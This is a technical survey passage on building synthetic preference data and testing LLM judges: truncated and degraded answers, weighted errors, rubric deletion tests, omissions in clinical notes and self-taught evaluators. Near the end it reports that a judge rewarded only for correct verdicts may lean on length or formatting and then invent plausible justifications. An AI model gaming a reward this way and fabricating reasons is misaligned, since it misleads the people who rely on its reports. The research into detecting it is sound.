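DPO gave similar results. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's. The length-corrected win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full answers and 25.2% after training on the first half of each answer. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than before training.

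Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal in preference data is concentrated near the beginning of the answers. In their example, two answers disagree about whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the first sentence of each shows which one is right. They also compared an existing DPO-trained model with the model it was trained from and found that the two differed most in the first tokens of an answer.

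Another possible explanation for the reward-model results is that the beginning is a good sample of the whole answer, because a careful writer is usually careful throughout. The second half would then contain much the same information, and a reward model trained only on second halves might do equally well. Under either explanation, a reader can often predict the label of an ordinary pair without finishing the answers.

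This finding does not support cutting only the rejected answer. When both answers lose half their text, both may stop mid-sentence, so the ending doesn't distinguish them. Their relative lengths also stay the same. For example, answers of 400 and 200 tokens become answers of 200 and 100. Length alone therefore predicts the chosen answer as accurately as before, and any length artefact in the original data remains. When the rejected answer is instead a copy of the chosen one with its second half removed, either the ending or the length can identify it every time. The two answers also share their first half, which is where Qi and colleagues found most of the signal in ordinary pairs.

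With DPO, the half that both answers share cancels out of the loss. On the rejected side, only the probability of stopping at the cut remains, assuming that the data mark the cut as the end of the answer. A fluent model almost never stops mid-clause, so it has little to learn there. But DPO measures change as a ratio, so lowering that probability from one in a million to one in two million reduces the loss as much as lowering it from one half to one quarter.

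## A graded series made by adding one flaw at a time

A program that follows a fixed rule does the same kind of damage every time, so a single clue is often enough to detect it. A language model can instead add a different kind of flaw at each step of a graded series. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, built such a series while developing Apertus, a family of fully open language models from Switzerland. They used the series to test an LLM judge and did not train Apertus on it.

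### Stacking the flaws

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, starts with a high-quality answer and rewrites it repeatedly. Each prompt contains the user's question, a history of the flaws already added and the latest version of the answer. Qwen first explains which new kind of flaw it will add, then writes the next version. The prompt lists eleven kinds: wrong facts, contradictory arguments, missing parts, poor order or layout, irrelevant material, bad spelling or grammar, misplaced certainty, ignored format requirements, skipped instructions, faulty reasoning, and a wrong or missing final answer.

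The prompt requires Qwen to keep all the earlier flaws, make each new one "SIGNIFICANT and HARD TO MISS", and add no notes or warnings that reveal the damage.

Here is an invented series of three steps for the question "How should I store leftover rice?"

| Step | New flaw | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Cool the rice within an hour and put it in the fridge. Eat it within a day. Reheat it only once, until it is steaming hot. |
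| 1 | bad spelling | Cool the rice within an hour and put it in the frige. Eat it within a day. Reheet it only once, untill it is steeming hot. |
| 2 | wrong fact | Cool the rice within an hour and put it in the frige. Eat it within a month. Reheet it only once, untill it is steeming hot. |
| 3 | poor order | Reheet it only once, untill it is steeming hot. Eat it within a month. Cool the rice within an hour and put it in the frige. |

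Each version contains all the flaws of the one before it, so ranking them only requires assuming that an extra flaw never improves an answer. This assumption is much easier to accept than a ranking of answers with unrelated flaws.

It can still fail, because some kinds of damage undo others. Suppose step 4 calls for removing part of the answer, and Qwen deletes the mistaken sentence about eating the rice within a month. The answer is now less complete, but it is also less likely to make anyone ill. The prompt forbids undoing earlier damage, but deleting a sentence also removes any error in it. Some of the eleven kinds of damage also overlap. For instance, contradictory arguments and faulty reasoning may be the same flaw.

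### What the series tested

The rewards for training Apertus came from two other sources. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers on ordinary topics. On controversial topics, Qwen3-32B acted as an LLM judge and rated how well each answer followed the Swiss AI Charter, a set of eleven principles the project had written for the purpose.

The degradation series was a check on this judge. Hernández-Cano and colleagues treated the step number as the true score, so a perfect judge would rank version 0 first, version 1 second and so on. They compared two ways of judging:

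- **Pointwise.** The judge sees one answer and rates it from 1 to 9. The final score is an average weighted by the probability the judge gives to each number. If it gives 60% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 10% to a 6, the score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.2. This produces fewer ties than whole numbers would.
- **Pairwise.** The judge sees two answers and decides which is better.

Pairwise judging did slightly better on the series, though Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no figures. It also requires more judgments. Ten answers need ten pointwise ratings, but 45 comparisons if each answer is compared with every other. The team therefore rated all the answers pointwise and then ranked only the top five pairwise, which takes at most ten comparisons. If the first round wrongly places a good answer sixth, the second round can't correct the mistake.

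The training algorithm, QRPO, then converted each reward to a rank, which was the share of ten answers from the model's starting version that scored no higher. An answer that matched or beat seven of the ten got 0.7, regardless of the margin. Only the order of the scores mattered, which suits a judge tested on a series where the order is known but the sizes of the gaps are not.

However, the series tested only part of what the judge has to assess. The charter covers accuracy and clear writing, but also how to handle conflicts between values and keep people in control of decisions. A judge that detects every misspelling in an answer about immigration may still be unable to tell whether the answer is fair.

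Qwen also judged the flaws it had planted, so the series may lack flaws that Qwen doesn't recognise. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at whether models have an advantage in judging errors they planted. GPT-4o planted most of the errors, yet it came sixth of seven as a judge. However, accuracy was up to 40 points lower on errors planted by a Claude model, even when the errors were rated equally subtle. The ranking of the judges changed much less, so a comparison between two judging methods is probably more reliable than either method's accuracy score.

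Another weakness is that each step adds a rewrite as well as a flaw. Qwen has rewritten version 3 three times, so a judge that gave lower scores to more heavily rewritten text would rank the series correctly even if it ignored the flaws. A control series, in which Qwen rewrites the answer without adding flaws, would identify such a judge.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used a control of this sort. An LLM judge rated answers from 1 to 7, and Kaplan first gave it two sets of ordinary answers from the same model. The true difference was zero by design, and the judge's ratings differed by −0.05 on average, within the margin of error. Kaplan then tested the judge on answers from versions of the model that skipped some of their computation, with losses known from earlier runs. The judge ordered these versions correctly,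 although the losses were about twice as large as predicted. Skipping computation produces flaws that a model really makes, but nobody knows in advance how large they are or which answers contain them.

### Flaws that are hard to miss

Asking for obvious flaws makes the labels more likely to be correct, because few people would prefer the worse version. It also makes the test easy, so a judge that fails it is clearly unfit for use, but one that passes may still miss small differences.

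Li, Liu and colleagues measured how large this gap can be. GPT-4o expanded correct answers to exam and general-knowledge questions into short explanations, then wrote a copy of each with one planted error. A separate GPT-4o call rated how subtle the error was, and GPT-4o tried again if it was too obvious. On the full set of 2,092 items, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro make 139 harder pairs by reworking both answers:

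| Judge | All hard pairs | Missing qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 52% |

The last column covers pairs in which the worse answer lacks a qualification, such as an exception to a rule. Five of the seven judges, including the best overall, did worse than chance on these pairs. There are only 30 such pairs, and all the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures matter little. But missing parts are one of the eleven kinds of flaw in the Apertus prompt, and a judge that catches large omissions could still prefer answers with small ones.

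Weak judges can fail on crude damage too. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged answers with five fixed rules, including truncation, shuffling and altered numbers, at two severity levels. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. When it chose a winner, it picked the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, its verdict stayed the same for only 48% of the pairs when the two answers were presented in the opposite order. These are rough estimates because there were only ten original answers per language. KC notes that the rules don't cover subtler damage, such as small factual errors or fluent fabrications.

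A judge can choose the right answer without finding the flaw, for example because it prefers the original's tone. *RankJudge* (2026) plants one flawed reply in a conversation and asks the judge to pick the better conversation, identify the bad reply and name the kind of flaw. A judge that picks the right conversation but points to the wrong reply was probably lucky. The Apertus series could support a similar check, since each step comes with Qwen's description of the new flaw.

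### Counting flaws and weighing them

The step number is the number of flaws in an answer, regardless of how serious they are. In the rice series, the second flaw could cause food poisoning, while the first and third are only annoying. This affects comparisons between series, but not the order within the series. An answer with bad spelling, poor order and an irrelevant remark would be at step 3, while an answer whose only flaw is the advice to keep rice for a month would be at step 1.

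Kaplan similarly points out that one wrong digit can make a whole answer false, while a semicolon in place of a comma may not matter.

Asking a model for errors of increasing severity doesn't produce equal steps in quality either. In *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a model planted errors at four levels, from "minor" to "critical", where almost everything is wrong. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the results 7.30, 7.05, 6.51 and 3.46 on average. The score fell by 0.25 and 0.54 points over the first two steps and by 3.05 over the last.

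An earlier method gave each planted error its own weight. Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, introduced SEScore, a model that scores a translation or other short text by comparing it with a reference text. They made its training data from ordinary sentences:

1. **Add errors.** A program makes up to five edits to a sentence, each of which inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps words. It keeps track of the words already changed, so no edit can overwrite an earlier one. This avoids the problem of the deleted rice advice.
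2. **Weigh each error.** After every edit, an entailment model estimates how likely it is that the old sentence implies the new one, and the reverse. If both probabilities are at least 0.9, the meaning has survived and the error costs 1 point. Otherwise it costs 5.
3. **Add up the costs.** The total lies between 0 and −25. SEScore learns to predict it from the original and the damaged sentence.

The weights of 1 and 5 come from a scheme that professional raters use for translations. Under this scheme, the rice answer would probably lose 1 point for the spelling mistakes, 5 for the wrong storage time and 1 for the poor order. The four versions would then score 0, −1, −6 and −7, instead of 0, −1, −2 and −3.

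Xu and colleagues compared SEScore with expert ratings of translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They used Kendall correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs that a metric orders as the experts do, minus the share that it reverses. These are averages over their four test sets:

| Metric | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| SEScore's base model, no planted errors | 0.089 |
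| SEScore, every error costs 1 | 0.171 |
| SEScore, errors cost 1 or 5 | 0.195 |
| PRISM, best earlier metric without human ratings | 0.154 |
| COMET, trained on human ratings | 0.189 |

A correlation of 0.195 means that SEScore agreed with the experts on about 60% of pairs. That is modest, but slightly better than a leading metric trained on human ratings. Xu and colleagues did use a small set of rated translations to choose their settings.

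The second and third rows compare counting errors with weighing them. Counting accounts for most of the improvement over the base model, and weighing adds a smaller amount. The weights could matter far more for ranking whole translation systems by their average score. On the 2020 Chinese-to-English test, the correlation with the experts' ranking was −0.06 when every error counted equally and 0.68 with the two weights. This may be because the systems made similar numbers of errors, but some systems' errors were more serious.

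The entailment test measures changes in meaning, so it can penalize an edit that removes nothing the reader wanted. Deleting the closing remark from the radiator answer would probably lower the score by 5 points even if no reader wanted the remark, because the shorter text no longer implies that the radiator will heat evenly. Xu and colleagues also found that SEScore had difficulty with punctuation errors, which the entailment model's training data don't represent.

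Finer scales have their own problems. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) defines nine levels of severity for factual errors, but in a pilot study a human rater could reliably distinguish only six. The order of the levels is also debatable. An answer built around a wrong central claim gets 3.0 and one with a small made-up detail, stated confidently, gets 3.5, though many readers would reverse these scores.

### Planted flaws as training data

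The Apertus team wanted obvious flaws for a test. For training, the best severity is an empirical question, and Rao and colleagues tried all four of their levels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct planted errors in good answers and then trained on both versions with KTO, a relative of DPO that labels answers as good or bad without needing pairs. These are the results on school mathematics, on one measure of truthfulness, and on average over seven scores:

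| Planted errors | Mathematics | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| minor | 64.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 |
| moderate | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.4 |
| major | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| critical | 62.1 | 45.7 | 64.4 |

The average rose with severity up to the "major" level, then fell almost to where it started. Rao and colleagues conclude that a rejected answer needs recognisable errors but must stay reasonable overall. School mathematics got worse at every severity level, which the average does not show.

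They also compared stacked flaws with single ones. The average score was 69.1 when each damaged answer combined errors of logic, correctness and invention, and 70.2 when each answer had one type and the dataset mixed all three. Stacking gave a higher score on school mathematics (79.5 against 75.4) but a much lower one on truthfulness (50.2 against 60.2). Neither approach is clearly better, and a series of stacked flaws has no obvious advantage as training data.

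Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, used rejected answers with a single flaw to train MediPhi, a small 3.8-billion-parameter language model for clinical text. They selected 130,852 examples from a synthetic collection of clinical tasks, each with an instruction, an input and a good output. The good output became the chosen answer, and GPT-4o produced the rejected one by introducing an error of one randomly drawn type. They instructed GPT-4o to make the answer only "marginally worse" than the original and keep it reasonable at first glance, which is nearly the opposite of the Apertus instruction.

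The twelve types were ambiguity, partial correctness, over-verbosity, brevity, unbalanced detail, poor style, factual inaccuracy, logical flaws, misinterpretation, simplistic reasoning, grammatical errors and spelling errors. Including both brevity and over-verbosity weakens length as an artefact. Suppose that all types are equally common, that brief answers are always shorter than the original and verbose ones always longer, and that the other ten types don't change the length. Choosing the longer answer is then right for one type, wrong for another and a coin toss for the rest:

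(1 + 0 + 10 × ½)/12 = 0.5

Flaws such as simplistic reasoning probably also shorten the answer, so length may still slightly predict which answer is chosen. The shorter length also makes the assumed ordering less certain, since a busy doctor might prefer the shorter version.

The DPO stage raised MediPhi's average score on a benchmark of twelve clinical datasets only slightly, from 43.0 to 43.4. Phi-3.5 mini, the general model underlying MediPhi, went through the same two training stages for comparison, and its average stayed at 42.2 after DPO. The full MediPhi pipeline gained 6.9 points over the original Phi-3.5 mini, almost all of it before DPO.

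MediPhi improved on eight of the twelve datasets, got worse on two and stayed the same on two. The largest gains, of 2.2 points each, were in assigning diagnosis codes to discharge letters and in extracting social information such as employment and alcohol use. Accuracy in finding a medical error in a clinical note fell from 35.0% to 34.4%. DPO trains a model to avoid writing planted errors, but here it did not make the model better at spotting them.

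Corbeil and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the small gain. The flaws may have been too slight, which would fit the weak results Rao and colleagues got with minor errors. MediPhi may also have had little left to learn from the chosen answers, because it had already been trained on the best examples from the same collection, probably including many of those answers.

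## Whether removed content is content people wanted

Deleting part of an answer makes it worse only if readers wanted that part. Here is an invented answer to "How do I hard-boil an egg?": "Lower the egg into boiling water and cook it for ten minutes. Cool it in cold water so that it peels easily. Remember that the water should be boiling when the egg goes in. Eggs are a delicious and versatile food. Adding salt to the water halves the cooking time."

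The table shows what happens when someone deletes one sentence and keeps the other four.

| Deleted sentence | Type | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the egg into boiling water… | essential fact | Much worse: the cooking time is gone |
| Cool it in cold water… | useful detail | Slightly worse: the egg is harder to peel |
| Remember that the water… | repetition | About the same |
| Eggs are a delicious… | padding | Slightly better: shorter, with nothing lost |
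| Adding salt… | false claim | Much better: nobody takes the egg out after five minutes |

A pipeline that deletes a random sentence would always mark the shorter answer as rejected. That label is right in two cases, wrong in two, and equally likely to be right or wrong in one, so its accuracy is (2 + ½)/5 = 0.5. Most good answers contain less unwanted content than this one, so the usual accuracy would be higher. But some of the wrong labels do harm. When the pipeline deletes the false claim, which comes last, the four sentences before it appear in both answers and cancel out of the DPO loss, so training on that pair directly raises the probability of the claim.

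*Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) gave an early warning that damaging the wrong phrases could make a model's summaries less factual. It created rejected summaries by having ChatGPT omit medically or legally important information or add unimportant information. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) also used edits in the opposite direction, with a model improving a weak summary to produce the chosen one. An omission could therefore appear in either the chosen or the rejected summary, depending on how important the omitted content was. In both projects, a language model determined what was important.

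### The hole left by a deletion

One way to test whether content matters is to remove it and see whether the answer gets worse. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rubrics on Trial* and found a flaw in the method. They work on rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring the answers to a prompt. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the score is the share that the answer meets.

Developers can use these scores as rewards in training, so an unnecessary criterion harms training. In one example, a rubric has one criterion for the correct answer, "Canberra", and two for style. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, while a correct answer that meets neither scores 1/3.

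The most direct way to test a new criterion would be to train one model with it and another without it, but this is too expensive to repeat for every criterion. Yang and colleagues prove that comparing answers from the untrained model gives the same verdict under idealised training, which makes the model meet every criterion and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Take the answers that meet the existing criteria. Let p be the share of them that also meet the new criterion, and let Δ be the average quality of those that meet it minus the average quality of those that don't. Adding the criterion then raises average quality by

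(1 − p)Δ

Suppose 75% of the answers meet the new criterion and have an average quality of 8 out of 10, while the rest average 6. The overall average is 7.5 without the criterion and 8 with it, a gain of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The first check of whether Δ is positive was a low-effort one that can be called the deletion test. A model writes an answer that meets all the criteria, then edits it as little as possible so that it violates only the new criterion. If an LLM judge prefers the original, the criterion seems to matter.

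The question in their counterexample is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. The existing criterion is to select 29 (option C), and the new one is to check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps. The original answer factorises the other three numbers, then explains that 29 has no divisors except 1 and itself. Editing it to violate the new criterion removes all the reasoning and leaves only "Answer: (C)". The judge prefers the original because it justifies its choice, but one step would have been enough.

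The edit leaves a gap where a competent writer would have put a shorter argument. In the formula, Δ compares the original with typical answers that violate the criterion, including good one-step answers. The edited copy is much worse than those answers, so the test overstates the criterion's value.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a fresh-answer test. Without seeing the original, a model writes the best answer it can while violating the new criterion. In this example, it points out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits this answer to meet the criterion, which splits the same argument into two steps. The judge finds the two versions equally good, so the criterion fails. A criterion enters the rubric only if it passes both tests.

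Using both tests also guards against a judge's bias toward unedited text, since any edit can make an answer clumsier. The edited copy violates the criterion in the deletion test but meets it in the fresh-answer test, so a judge that merely preferred unedited text would not approve any criterion on both tests.

### How well the tests work

In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro added a plausible but harmful criterion to 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric, either by reading both rubrics or by comparing answers written to satisfy them. The table shows how often the models were right.

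| Benchmark | DeepSeek, from rubrics | DeepSeek, from answers | Gemini Flash-Lite, from rubrics | Gemini Flash-Lite, from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72% | 84% | 36% | 77% |
| HealthBench | 40% | 91% | 15% | 76% |
| ResearchQA | 38% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

In five of the six cases, reading the rubrics was less accurate than guessing, which would score 50%. A plausible extra requirement apparently makes a rubric look more thorough. Comparing answers worked much better, but the added criteria were harmful rather than just unnecessary, so this experiment provides little evidence about the problem with removing content.

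The ablations, which switch off one part of the method at a time, are more informative. Yang and colleagues built rubrics one criterion at a time and used them to pick the better answer in nine sets of preference pairs:

| How criteria were selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection, rubric written in one go | 71.1% |
| Comparing the rubric texts | 74.3% |
| Deletion test only | 76.1% |
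| Fresh-answer test only | 77.3% |
| Both tests | 79.2% |

Despite its flaw, the deletion test alone produced five of the eight points gained. Using both tests was better than using either one alone on eight of the nine sets; the exception was a set of coding problems. The fresh-answer test also made the rubrics more robust when the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted.

The rubrics also worked as training rewards. Training with them raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate from 29.1% to 38.5%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 35.7%. With the newer Qwen3-4B, they beat the best competing rubrics by only 0.1 points.

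The same flaw affects preference pairs made by deletion. A recipe that starts the egg in cold water works without a step for putting it into boiling water. Deleting that step from the original recipe leaves instructions that nobody can follow. A model trained on that pair may learn that recipes must mention boiling water, or only that instructions shouldn't have gaps.

Both tests rely on an LLM judge, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code. Studies of clinical notes show that LLM judges also handle missing information poorly.

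### Missing facts in clinical notes

A good clinical summary leaves out most of what the patient said. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the importance of a fact depends on the case. A patient's trip to Vermont is usually irrelevant to her tiredness, but it may be critical if the doctor suspects Lyme disease.

Their metric gives each omitted fact a penalty of 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. If a fact is one of n facts that point to the same underlying mechanism, its penalty is also at least 1/n. Omitting the trip to Vermont would therefore carry a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1 if nothing else suggested Lyme disease. Three doctors agreed with the metric's importance ratings for 89% of the facts they checked.

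Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used deletions of known importance to test LLM judges. They studied AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. In three earlier human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

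They made most of their omissions in four steps:

1. **List the facts.** A model lists what the transcript establishes, without seeing any note. Another model call then repairs a clinician's note to match the list.
2. **Grade them.** Two models from different companies grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, using written guidelines. If they disagree, the lower grade counts.
3. **Find every mention.** In these notes, 32% of the facts appeared more than once.
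4. **Delete and check.** A program deletes either every mention of a fact or only the main one. Two models then check that the right text is gone, that no other fact has disappeared and that the note still reads naturally.

Of 126 attempts to delete a fact completely, 55 failed the checks. In 29 of these, some trace of the fact survived elsewhere in the note, and 28 notes no longer read naturally. Deleting a sentence without checking may therefore leave some of the information in place.

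Grading importance was also difficult. Without the guidelines, two models' grades agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With the guidelines, kappa was 0.66, but for a different pair of models and a larger set of facts. A clinician from outside the project used the guidelines to grade 12 findings from a companion study, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on three.

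### What the judges missed

The test set had 293 notes with an omission and 202 with added or altered content, each paired with an intact version. The judges assessed every note separately. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which differed in whether the judge had to check for completeness, gave a verdict or a score, and answered once or eight times. With ties counted as half, the designs ranked the intact note higher in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with omissions. When the missing fact was critical, the best design reached only 68%.

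Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to. This may also be why the judges Li, Liu and colleagues tested had trouble with missing qualifications.

Changing the judge's instructions helped only a little. Fox and colleagues took a judge that their company used in production and tried three versions of its prompt:

| Instruction about omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
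|---|---|---|
| Omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| No instruction | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

The judge flagged incomplete notes hardly more often than intact ones when it had no instruction about omissions. Telling it to report omissions roughly doubled its detection rate, but it still missed three quarters of them.

Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of narrow ones produced a larger improvement. A model lists the facts in the transcript, grades them and checks whether each one is in the note. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the omissions and gave false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. A method that needed less compute used a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that told the judge to list and check the facts itself. It caught 36.9% of the omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of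 intact notes, but only when the judge could reason before answering.

On a held-out part of the test set, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%, so the list alone accounts for about a quarter of the improvement.

The importance grades also made a large difference. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so one missing fact barely changed the percentage. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging notes that fell below a cut-off percentage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes that lacked any critical fact caught 20.6%. Flagging missing supporting facts as well raised detection to 59.0% on the full test set but also flagged 35.7% of the intact notes, because good notes routinely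 leave such facts out.

That last result affects the ordering assumption because, if good notes often lack supporting facts, deleting a supporting fact doesn't reliably make a note worse. A label based on such a deletion is much less certain than one based on deleting a drug allergy.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the fact-checking method themselves. In their main comparison, they also didn't let the judges reason. When they did, one ordinary judge improved from 57% to 67% on the held-out pairs, still well below 79%. The detection rates also don't apply to real notes from commercial scribes, which have gaps throughout instead of one planted omission. On those notes, false alarms rose to 22% for the fact-checking method and 44% for the single prompt.

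Both methods did poorly when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but stated in full elsewhere. The first caught none of 57 such cases, and the second caught four. It is debatable whether these cases count as omissions, since a careful reader of the whole note could still find the fact. For the same reason, preference pairs made from them would have doubtful labels.

### Learning importance from what people include

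Grades that a model assigns by following guidelines are still model judgments. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead learned what matters from summaries that clinicians had already written. They collected 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes and a clinician's summary of each stay. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether its content appeared in the summary. About 6% appeared directly, 30% indirectly and 64% not at all.

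They then trained a small model to predict a sentence's salience, meaning the probability that a clinician would include its content. They measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen included sentence above a randomly chosen excluded one from the same admission. The salience model scored 0.828, and GPT-5-mini, asked to judge importance directly, scored 0.806. Ranking sentences by length scored 0.593, so salience is not just a matter of length.

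The gap between 0.828 and 0.806 is small, and the labels themselves are imperfect. GPT-5-mini's labels had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.45 with those of two clinicians, who had a kappa of 0.65 with each other. A blinded review gives stronger evidence. For 25 new admissions, Lin and colleagues had an LLM write the summary, took the 100 most salient sentences from the notes and used a judge to find those the summary didn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates, along with ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance:

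| Source of importance | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' past summaries | 141 of 250 | 71 of 250 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83 of 250 | 17 of 250 |

The learned model found 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5-mini, and the whole check cost about a sixth as much. However, the reviewers saw no control sentences that were safe to omit, so it is unclear how readily they would confirm any candidate. They also disagreed on about half of the 141 sentences, so even a well-chosen deletion may remove something that only some clinicians want.

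Lin and colleagues built the salience model to check summaries, but a degradation pipeline could also use it to choose which content to delete. The main risk is that the model learns clinicians' habits, including bad ones. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. More than half of all the discrepancies were missing facts, though some of the notes were deliberately brief. One doctor's lapse makes little difference across thousands of summaries, but if most doctors leave out a fact, the model will treat it as unimportant. Salience also measures how often clinicians include something, not how much harm leaving it out would do.

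A user's general preference for short answers is an even weaker guide to what can be cut. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models with a stored user preference for brevity left out decision-critical information at rates between 23% and 68%. The main effect of a one-line instruction was to add a notice that something was missing. Deciding what had to stay before writing the answer lowered the rates to between 10% and 44%, still 7 to 28 percentage points higher than without the stored preference.

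Establishing importance and checking each deletion makes the labels more expensive. Fox and colleagues spent about $241 on model calls to find mentions, grade facts, and make and check the deletions. This produced 185 usable omission pairs at about $1.30 each, not counting the cost of the lists of facts. By Fan and colleagues' estimate for public preference datasets, a label from an LLM judge costs about a quarter of a cent. The judge is the better choice for flaws it can detect, but when facts are missing, even the best of the eight judge designs would mislabel more than a third of the pairs.

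## A good answer to a changed question

A rejected answer can be fluent, complete and accurate if it answers the wrong question. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used such answers to train an LLM judge without human preference labels. A model answers an instruction, changes the instruction slightly and answers the new version well. The second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original instruction. Like methods that have a model describe a distorted image or use a smaller model to write the answer, this one doesn't damage the text itself.

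### Two good answers to different questions

Here is an invented pair:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet? |
| Chosen answer | Blot up the wine with a dry cloth. Dab the stain with cold water and a little wool detergent, then blot it dry. |
| Changed instruction | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? |
| Rejected answer | Rinse the stain under cold running water. Rub in some detergent, then put the shirt in the washing machine. |

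The changed instruction is used only to write the rejected answer and is never shown to the judge. Wang and colleagues showed a model the original instruction and the chosen answer. They asked it for a new instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical", followed by a high-quality answer that would suit the new instruction but not the original.

This removes many of the artefacts that fixed rules leave behind. The rejected answer is complete, keeps its sentences in order and contains no planted error. It also shares its topic with the chosen answer, unlike an answer taken from a random prompt, so the judge has to check what the instruction asked for. Some artefacts may remain, because the model has already seen the chosen answer when it writes the rejected one, which could affect length or layout.

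The label can also be wrong if the instruction changes too little. If the new question were about a wool rug, its answer would work just as well for the carpet.

Even with correct labels, a judge mainly learns relevance, for much the same reason that it learns topic from random mismatches. The best possible score now depends on how much more common an answer is for the original instruction than for the changed one. Suppose 90% of answers to the carpet question and 10% of answers to the shirt question suit a carpet, and 80% of the carpet-suited answers to each question are careful. The ratio is (0.9 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8) = 9 for careful carpet answers and (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2) = 9 for careless ones. Quality cancels out again, so the judge doesn't learn from these pairs to prefer careful carpet answers, though it may already prefer them if it starts as a capable language model.

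### Training on correct verdicts

The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it needs examples of reasoning as well as labels. Wang and colleagues had it produce these itself:

1. **Make the pairs.** They took 20,582 reasoning instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral, wrote both answers to each.
2. **Sample verdicts.** The judge compares the two answers 15 times, with fresh reasoning each time.
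3. **Keep a correct one.** One of the verdicts that match the label goes into the training data, along with its reasoning. If none match, the pair is dropped.
4. **Retrain.** The original model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is fine-tuned on the kept reasoning. The result is the judge for the next round.

Mixtral judged the pairs for the first round. As the judge improves, it should get more of the difficult pairs right, so more of those pairs enter the training data.

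The third step is a weak check on the labels. If each verdict matches the label with probability p, independently of the others, the pair survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)^15

A judge that picked at random would keep 99.997% of pairs. A judge that disagreed with a label nine times in ten would still keep the pair 79% of the time, and the training data would then include one of the rare arguments for the wrong answer.

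An example from Wang and colleagues shows how this could matter. The instruction asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers use the same formula and get 35%, but the first calls the result a percentage difference and the second calls it a percentage increase. The judge gives them equal marks on four of five criteria, then picks the first on the grounds that its term is more specific. "Percentage increase" is arguably more accurate, since 35% is the increase from 12,000 to 16,200. Training on such reasoning may teach a judge to invent reasons for a verdict.

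In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem. A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts may rely on length or formatting and then write plausible criteria to justify its choice. To prevent this, they reward a correct verdict only to the extent that the differences the judge names match a list of verified ones.

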